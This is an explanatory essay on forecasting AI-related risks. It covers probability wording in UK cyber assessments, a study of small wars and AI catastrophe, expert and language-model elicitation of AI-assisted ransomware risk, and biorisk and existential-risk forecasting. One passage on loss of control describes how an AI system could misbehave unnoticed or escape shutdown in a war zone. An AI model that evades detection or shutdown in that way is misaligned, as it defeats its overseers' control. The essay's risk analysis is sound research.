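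Even a clear rise in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber attacks would not show that the forecast was right, because the forecast is about what AI causes. NCSC wrote in 2024 that such a rise "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. That claim is too strong, because impact can rise for other reasons. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, which raises the impact for that year whether or not the attackers used AI.

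The forecast about the time between disclosure and exploitation would be a better test, because researchers can measure that time. But NCSC said only that it had "shrunk to days", which could mean two days or nine. It could have made the forecast easy to score by naming a dataset and giving the average for 2025.

NCSC's newer forecasts are partly better in this respect. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and several judgements in the annual review cover the period to 2028. NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure. A single well-documented attack would prove this right, though investigators would have to establish that the malware used AI. NCSC also expects hostile states to use AI "routinely", which is much harder to judge.

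### How the words reached the public

NCSC chose "highly likely" for the ransomware forecast, meaning about 80–90%. The page title of Constantin's article uses "likely", which means 55–75%, although the article's first sentence has the correct term. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) has "likely" in the summary and "will" in the headline. NCSC's own news story, *Cyber chief* (2026), also has no probability word in its headline, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

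The probability words in earlier assessments were also changed. When Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, presented the 2025 assessment, he said AI "is going to" increase the frequency and intensity of attacks, where the analysts had written "almost certainly". Tech Monitor, which quoted him, changed another "almost certainly" to "likely". In 2024, NCSC's press release said AI was "expected" to increase the ransomware threat. The assessment said "likely", and "expected" isn't on the yardstick.

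Someone who read only the headlines could not have used the yardstick, because the headlines left out the terms it defines. A numerical probability in a headline, such as "80–90% chance of AI ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028", would be harder to overstate or understate by accident.

### Small wars and three hypotheses

Most research on AI and war is about conflict between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine the rest: civil wars, proxy wars, wars that involve smaller states, and conflicts with armed groups that are not states. They ask whether these "small wars" are much less important than great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk, or whether the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They test three hypotheses:

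1. Small wars make great-power war more likely.
2. Small wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
3. Small wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI.

For the first two, they break the risk into factors that multiply together. One model follows a small war that draws in great powers:

> risk = rate of small wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that this escalates × (1 − chance that someone defuses it)

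They write the result as the probability of a great-power war given a small one. But the first factor is a frequency, so the product is the expected number of great-power wars that start this way in a given period.

A second model covers indirect effects, such as distrust and arms racing. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect". An instability effect of 1 means small wars make no difference, and a higher value means they add to the danger. The terrorism model is simpler. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the rate of attempted attacks by their success rate and their severity.

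The main objection to the first hypothesis is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high but that people kept defusing it, with hours to decide and well-tested ways of talking to each other. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. AI could leave less time to decide, and convincing fakes could make the other side's messages harder to trust.

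The record of no escalations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if 40 such conflicts each had an independent 5% chance of escalating, there would be about a 13% chance that none did. But the record does not show that the danger was high either. AI might also help governments manage crises, and proxies let a great power fight for limited aims without openly going to war. Kempkey and colleagues accept that these objections are unresolved and that the effect may be small.

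### What the ratings say

Overall, Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely" that more small wars would raise the chance of great-power war as AI advances. They give the same rating to the claim about terrorism. The table shows their ratings of how probable it is that each factor in the terrorism model will increase, first in the near term and then in the future.

| Route | Attempts | Success | Severity | Confidence |
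|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups acquire skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely, then unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps plan attacks | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Low |

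The confidence column rates the evidence behind each judgement, which NCSC's assessments do not do. Confidence is "low" for coordination because nobody has yet seen AI enable cooperation between armed groups that was impossible before. There is more evidence for the first route. Drug cartels in Mexico made 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, and cartel members have since reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. However, the attacks increased before those reports, so the figures do not show that the training caused the increase. The evidence so far is of human skill spreading, and Kempkey and colleagues say that extending this to AI is an inference.

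In the great-power models, Kempkey and colleagues rate several things "somewhat likely", including the chance that de-escalation will get harder. This term is not on the yardstick. They explain that near-term ratings are generally one step lower than future ones, so "likely" becomes "somewhat likely". On the yardstick, the step below "likely" is "realistic possibility" (40–50%), which they also use in the terrorism model. Readers therefore can't tell whether "somewhat likely" means 40–50%, the lower part of "likely", or something in the gap between the two ranges.

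### Direction without size

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their probability words apply only to the direction of a change, not its size. "Highly likely" in the success column means an 80–90% chance that the success rate will rise by any amount, however small. They add that the yardstick was made for discrete events, such as an attack, and fits gradual changes less well.

Multiplying the ratings is therefore a mistake, even though the models multiply the factors. The future ratings for the war-zone route are "unlikely" for attempts, "highly likely" for success and "realistic possibility" for severity. The midpoints of these ranges are 30%, 85% and 45%. If the factors are independent, the product of the midpoints, about 11%, is the chance that all three rise. But the expected harm goes up if even one factor rises and the others stay the same. The chance of at least one rise is 1 − (0.7 ×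 0.15 × 0.55), or about 94%.

If a factor can also fall, we can no longer tell from the ratings even whether expected harm will rise or fall. Suppose the success rate rises by 10% and the number of attempts falls by 20%. Expected harm is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of what it was, a fall of 12%. Working this out requires the sizes of the changes, which the ratings don't include.

The missing effect sizes also weaken the study's main conclusion. Kempkey and colleagues call the view that small wars matter much less than great-power war "poorly supported" for the first two hypotheses, and they want its defenders to carry more of the burden of argument. But that view is about how much risk small wars add. Even if small wars almost certainly add to the risk of catastrophe, they could add a hundredth of what great-power rivalry does. The study makes a good case for investigating the question, and Kempkey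 and colleagues say that they have not measured the ratio.

Every rating also assumes that smaller states and armed groups get AI systems capable enough to matter. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast whether or when this will happen, so their ratings are conditional, and a reader who wants the overall probability must also estimate how likely the assumption is to hold. If a reader thinks it "likely" that AI spreads in this way, and that the war-zone route will not raise the success rate unless it does, the "highly likely" rating becomes 0.55 × 0.80 to 0.75 × 0.90, or about 44–68%. The bottom of that range falls under "realistic possibility".

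### Multiplying words along a chain

Probability words can be multiplied when each one gives the chance that a step will happen and all the steps are necessary. An analyst might write that a group will "likely" obtain a capable model, that it will "likely" get past the safeguards, and that it will then "likely" find a vulnerable target. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is between 0.55³ and 0.75³, or 17–42%. Other terms shrink in the same way:

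| Term for each of three steps | Range for each step | Range for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 86–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 51–73% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 17–42% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 6–13% |

A chain of three "likely" steps is therefore never "likely" as a whole. Its probability could be anything from "highly unlikely" to a "realistic possibility", and if each step has the middle value of 65%, the chain comes to 27%, which is "unlikely". A reader who has just seen "likely" three times could easily think the whole chain is likely. The analyst should calculate the chain's probability and print it, which some researchers do by putting numbers on every step of a cyberattack from the start.

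The result also depends on the steps being independent, and steps that all rely on the spread of AI are not. Suppose there is a 75% chance that capable AI spreads widely, and each of the three steps has an 80% chance of happening if it does and a 20% chance if it does not. Each step still has a 65% chance on its own, but the chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³, or about 39%, compared with 27% for independent steps. An analyst can avoid the problem by rating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

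Kempkey and colleagues face a similar difficulty across their hypotheses. The spread of AI appears in both the arms-race route to great-power war and the war-zone route to terrorism, so adding the two risks together may count it twice. But the routes may also reinforce each other, which would make the total larger. Kempkey and colleagues name the shared causes but do not try to work out which effect is bigger.

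### No parameters for loss of control

For the third hypothesis, Kempkey and colleagues decline to build a multiplied model because they think the evidence is too speculative and even rough parameters would imply false precision. They describe three ways a small war could make loss of control more likely or more harmful. Armies under pressure might deploy AI systems before making them safe. Weakened governments might hand over decisions and access that officials used to control. In a war zone, it may be hard to notice that a system is misbehaving, trace the cause, or reach the system and shut it down.

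Each route has a counterargument. A commander whose life depends on a weapon may prefer one that behaves predictably. AI could help a struggling government keep better records, and satellite images could make a war zone easier to observe. Kempkey and colleagues call all three routes "plausible", with different qualifications, and conclude that small wars "could potentially" increase the harm from loss of control.

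"Could potentially" rules out almost nothing, and the government's guidance tells analysts to avoid such wording. Kempkey and colleagues do explain why they use it, but they could have chosen a term from the yardstick and rated their confidence as low, as they did for coordination between armed groups. They also depart from that wording in the detailed discussion, where they call the deployment route "plausible and likely". A reader who has just used the yardstick for two hypotheses could reasonably take "likely" to mean 55–75%.

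Expressing the parameters in words would not have helped much here anyway. The invented expert who put the probability of loss of control at 0.6% gave the three steps leading to it probabilities of 30%, 10% and 20%. On the yardstick, these are "unlikely", "highly unlikely" and "highly unlikely". Multiplying the ranges for those terms gives 0.25% to 1.4%, all of which falls under "remote chance".

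## Expert estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a much more transparent assessment than NCSC's. They used structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates. They split cyberattacks into steps, asked experts for a number at each step, and explained how they combined the answers.

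The work came out in three papers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on one step of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

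### Splitting an attack into factors

For each kind of attack, the researchers multiply four things:

> expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt

The nine attacks range from amateurs redirecting invoices by email to state spies stealing weapons designs. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them. In that scenario, a criminal gang of about ten people gets into a company with 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched flaw in a public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

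The researchers first estimated the risk without AI, using police reports, security companies' figures and past cases. These are their most likely values:

| Factor | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 (range 1–40) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (range 75–500) |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code there | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
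| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

Two more factors, the size of the ransom and the victim's recovery costs, make up the damage. Each percentage is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps. Multiplying all six gives about 3.3%, so roughly one attempt in 30 ends in a payment. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would collect about 66 ransoms. At the typical payment of $550,000 given in the experts' briefing, they would collect about $36 million a year. This rough sum leaves out recovery costs and a few steps that almost always succeed.

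Some of these inputs come from multiplying several guesses together. To reach their figure of ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that about 200 had the right size and skill, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. They were unsure about the second 40% because their sources measured different things.

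An expert reviewed each set of baseline figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one expert. His comments on all three favoured a value closer to the original. For running malicious code, they had raised the probability from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. But he knew that some values might be false, and he described two of the false ones as only "a little high".

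### From a benchmark task to an attacker's chances

To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues had to connect a model's test results to what criminals could do with the model. Their pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They showed cybersecurity experts five of the puzzles in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study.

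Nine of the 20 experts they invited took part in the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts worked in two separate groups. These are the groups' average estimates after discussion:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
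|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Exploiting a flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Getting around limits on Python code | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% |
| Escaping from a Python sandbox | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% |
| Getting past a web firewall | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Models have since become far stronger, so the most relevant rows are now the bottom ones, where the groups disagree most.

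Group A argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles were a poor guide to real malware development, which involves many connected problems. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. More puzzles would not settle the disagreement, because the groups interpreted puzzle results differently.

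Of the 29 estimates that experts gave both before and after discussion, 25 changed by five percentage points or less. The largest change, from 75% to 30%, brought one outlier close to everyone else. But the discussions may also have moved the groups' estimates further apart. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had led them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. A study with only one group could not have shown how much the answer depended on who took part.

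The experts also made different assumptions about the victim's defences, the time available, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. For the later study, the researchers defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

They also added BountyBench, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities that earned their finders a reward. It is closer to real attacks than Cybench, but it exposed the further problem that models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The researchers ranked the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best model with published results had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the largest such sum that does not exceed 113, so the researchers treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

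Some parts of the attack have no suitable benchmark. For example, the experts had to use hacking tasks to judge how well a model would help a gang negotiate a ransom, and this was one of the steps they disagreed on most.

### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

Both studies with human experts used the IDEA protocol, a form of the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. IDEA has four steps:

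1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the scenario alone and gives a first estimate with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the estimates and look for large disagreements, which the experts then discuss. In the larger study, superforecasters led this discussion online.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate. Nobody has to change their mind or agree with the group.
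4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

In the pilot, experts gave a single percentage each time. In the larger study, they answered four questions for every factor and every level of AI ability:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

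People asked for a 90% range usually give one that is too narrow. The four questions are meant to reduce this overconfidence by having people choose a range first and then judge how much to trust it.

The ransomware scenario had ten factors, and the researchers chose five benchmark tasks for each. Every expert therefore had to answer the four questions 50 times before the discussion and 50 times after it, and so gave 400 numbers, plus reasons. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

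### Combining three experts' answers

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that the gang gets into the network with help from a certain model. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range rescaled to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55% | 75% | 65% | 75% | 53–77% |
| Ben | 60% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50–95% |
| Chloe | 58% | 70% | 62% | 90% | 58–70% |

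The first three columns of numbers are not directly comparable, because Ben trusts his range much less than Chloe trusts hers. The usual solution in IDEA is to stretch or shrink each range to a common level of confidence:

> new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / confidence
>
> new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / confidence

For Ben, 90/60 is 1.5, so his range extends 1.5 times as far from his best guess in each direction. Chloe's range stays the same.

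The organisers then have to pool the answers into one. The mean of the three best guesses is 69% and the median is 65%. The median gives less weight to Ben's high figure, which helps if he misread the question but not if he knows something the others don't. Averaging the rescaled ranges gives about 54–81%, which leaves out Ben's view that the chance could be as high as 95%.

Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers instead of using this rescaling formula or averaging the ranges. The curve peaks at the expert's best guess, and the share of probability between the lowest and highest values matches the expert's stated confidence. Ben's curve would put 60% of the probability between 60% and 90%. The researchers then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer makes many random draws. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's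 curves, and multiplies the values to get a figure for yearly damage.

Using one expert's estimates for a whole run matters because someone who expects AI to help with one step often expects it to help with others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe expect 220, 600 and 200 attempts per gang per year. Multiplying each expert's two best guesses gives 143, 480 and 124 successful break-ins, with a mean of 249 and a median of 143. Averaging each factor first would give 0.69 × 340, or about 235. Even with only two factors, taking the mean of the experts' results instead of the median raises the answer by 74%.

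The spread of the simulated results shows how uncertain the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so readers can't use it to estimate the chance of an exceptionally bad year.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Murray and colleagues pick each expert equally often, whatever the expert's record. In a method that Roger Cooke published in 1991, experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

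Out of 20 true answers, a well-calibrated expert should have about one below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two invented experts:

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
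|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Eva | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Eva was overconfident, since eight answers fell outside her ranges when only two should have. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen limit. If the two experts' ranges were equally informative, Dev would get about 160 times as much weight as Eva. Such extreme weights are risky when there are few test questions, because a little luck can change them a lot.

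Weighting experts' estimates does not always change the result much. In 2019, Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to combine 22 experts' estimates of how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Scalable Delphi* and found that the published weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the result with equal weights.

Ice-sheet researchers can write test questions for experts from decades of measurements, but there is hardly any data for writing such questions about AI-assisted attacks. Criminals do not publish their failed attempts, victims often keep quiet, and nobody has measured how much a given model raises a gang's success rate. Experts can be tested on how models score on benchmarks, but an expert could predict those scores well and still know little about criminals. The field also changes so fast that questions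 based on last year's data may test outdated knowledge.

Controlled experiments could supply some test questions by comparing how people perform with and without AI. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before such experiments begin. But the experiments can test only existing models, and nobody can run a realistic one with state spies.

### What the nine experts' answers came to

The nine experts expected AI to raise the total risk from the ransomware scenario, and to raise it more as models solved harder benchmark tasks. They agreed much more closely on probabilities than on the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the size of the damage, partly because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about the counts and the damage also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

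Some experts thought that AI would increase the number of ransomware gangs by letting new criminals enter the business. Others replied that skill was not the main barrier, because ransomware providers want new partners to have a reputation and pay a deposit. LockBit, once the most active provider, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. If the second group is right, even a model that could do all the technical work would not add many gangs.

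A few large estimates had a big effect on the total. The mean of the simulated results, the "expected" damage, was higher than at least three-quarters of them. A decision-maker who saw only the mean would not know this.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the other experts' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

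The researchers publish their exact numbers so that critics can point to the step they disagree with, which is hard to do with a single word such as "likely". They do not recommend using those numbers for decisions.

### How errors multiply

The most obvious weakness of multiplying estimates is that their errors multiply too. The ransomware scenario multiplies nine factors to get the yearly ransom total. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.4. If all nine estimates are 1.5 times too high, the total is 38 times too high.

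The experts are quite likely to err in the same direction, because they all see the same briefing and work from the same assumptions. The researchers assume that criminals can get past a model's safeguards and that defenders add no new defences in response, both of which raise the estimated risk. They also leave out completely new kinds of attack and give little weight to rare, enormous losses, which lowers it. Simulating one expert at a time preserves the links between that expert's answers, but it cannot correct an error that all nine share.

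Dividing the risk with AI by the risk without it cancels some of these errors. If the true number of gangs is three times the estimate in both cases, the ratio stays the same. The estimates are therefore more reliable for judging which risk AI raises more than for putting either risk in dollars.

An expert asked for a single overall estimate would still make these errors, because they would have to guess the same things without writing them down. Splitting the risk into steps lets others find and correct a bad number, but it can also leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when past data describe the result of a step better than they describe its parts.

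### Language models as panel members

The nine experts took weeks or months to complete one ransomware scenario. By the time such a panel finishes, newer AI models may have replaced the ones it considered. The questions refer to benchmark tasks, so the organisers can reuse the answers for a newer model, but only until models can solve every task.

For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of human experts. Barrett and other researchers had proposed this earlier in 2025 for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe for a particular use. Barrett's group had language models play 50 experts from different fields and reported that the variety improved the predictions. Murray's group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, each described in more detail than Barrett's, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence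 officer.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of counts and costs were up to 70% lower, and their estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' estimate. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that model can also solve the easier ones.

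In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of 2025 raised the risk. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, they appeared to lower it. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from the shape of their ranges. For counts and costs, the researchers calculate the mean as (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. With invented values of 1, 10 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10.

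In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz proposed running the whole Delphi process with language models. Five simulated experts make separate estimates, another model summarises their reasons without naming anyone, and the five then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz tested the simulated experts against known results from three hacking benchmarks, which have published success rates for between 10 and 23 AI agents each. They hid one rate at a time, showed the simulated experts the rest, and asked for the missing rate in a single round.

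GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became almost useless. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. The panels were therefore relying mostly on knowledge of which AI systems are stronger. That knowledge helps predict test results, but it isn't evidence that the panels can predict whether a criminal would succeed.

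The simulated experts were also less varied than five people would be. On the ransomware questions, different characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 after, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 and 4.4. Adding a second model therefore gives more independent opinions than adding more characters.

### Agreement with human experts

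Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels the pilot's malware questions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was therefore close to one side of an unresolved disagreement between experts. Claude Opus 4.1 gave even higher estimates than Group A, whereas Murray and colleagues' simulated experts had tended to give estimates closer to those of the more cautious humans. If different models match different groups of experts, a match can't show which group is right.

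On the ransomware questions, the panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but differed more on counts. They also estimated ransom payments below the level without AI, because four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from $165,000, the product of the 30% chance of payment and the $550,000 payment listed in the briefing. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panels' written reasons, but they looked for it because the answers disagreed with the human ones. They could easily have missed a misunderstanding that happened to produce agreement.

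The panels did worse on ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human experts' figure of 120. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. Adding measurements published since the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. With human experts, this update would have required a new panel.

Agreement with human experts shows that a language model has interpreted the question correctly and can apply the arguments that specialists use. Researchers can therefore use a model to quickly test the wording of a question before experts spend a month on it, or to see which evidence affects an answer. But the answer may still be inaccurate, because the models learned from text that experts wrote and were given the same briefing, and can easily repeat the experts' mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz accept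 that none of their tests can prove the estimates right.

Real attacks could provide a better test. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If no such rise appears, at least one of the estimates or assumptions behind the prediction is probably wrong. If attacks do rise, it would be harder to tell whether AI was the cause, as with NCSC's forecasts.

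## Forecasts of AI-assisted pandemics and the record of such forecasts

Large epidemics that people start, by accident or on purpose, are too rare for data to reveal a badly wrong estimate of their risk, as data eventually should for ransomware attacks. Nobody can start an epidemic as an experiment either. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked experts how much AI would raise the risk of such an epidemic. It has also begun to score an earlier tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe and answered many shorter-term questions.

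### Epidemic risk with and without AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists, most chosen for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without further conditions and then for 13 scenarios in which language models had gained some ability. The table gives some of the experts' median answers.

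| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The safeguards combine protections that stop users from getting around the models' restrictions with a law that requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

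The safeguards lower the risk from 1.25%, not from 1.5%. A reader could miss this in the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which gives 1.5% and 0.4% but omits 1.25%.

All four figures count as a "remote chance" on the UK's probability yardstick, so an analyst who used it could not have told readers that the experts expected AI to multiply the risk by five.

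### What a conditional forecast adds

A year without such an epidemic in 2028 would not show whether 0.3% was right, because it would fit 1.5% almost as well. But researchers can already give a model the virology test. A conditional forecast links this untestable risk to a result that anyone with the test can check, and the experts commit to that link before they know the result. A government could use the forecast to decide in advance which test result should trigger a screening law.

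Most participants thought that AI would not match the best virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared models with five teams of virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. The institute thinks that models had probably also met another of its conditions, on long written answers about biological threats.

This doesn't automatically make the risk 1.5%. The institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies that the models reach the result in the first quarter of 2026. If *p* is an expert's probability for that, and *r* is the risk if it does not happen, the baseline has to be the average of the two cases:

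> 0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can be at most 20%. If *p* is 10%, *r* is about 0.17%. An expert who gave both median answers must therefore have thought the result improbable. (The medians may come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly.)

An expert who is surprised in this way might conclude that models became dangerous sooner than expected, or that the test measures less of what a would-be attacker needs than the expert had assumed. In the second case, 1.5% is too high.

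### Choosing conditions worth checking

Forecasters learn little from an event they already expected. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI development was. Their median forecasts rose to 20.5% and 18%, respectively, when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. They thought that AI beating humans on a benchmark of day-long tasks would not be very informative, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

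Conditions that almost nobody expects are not much use either. In the example with a *p* of 10%, the expert has a 10% chance of raising the estimate by 1.2 percentage points and a 90% chance of lowering it by about 0.13, so the estimate moves by 0.24 points on average. A condition that would raise the risk to 15%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, moves the estimate by 0.03 points on average.

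In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this kind, the value of information, to look for better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. Those that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

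Even so, the best question, whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The most informative warning sign would therefore itself be a disaster. The experts cared more than the superforecasters did about whether developers had aligned AI with human aims. These results are tentative because there were only eight raters and some of their forecasts were snap judgements.

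The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses slow and rapid AI progress as broader conditions.

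### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and some were about events as late as 2100. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

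Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for superforecasters and for the roughly 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| AI causes | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
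| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. One participant later recalled that feedback usually took more than a week and that most teammates' notes were hard to follow.

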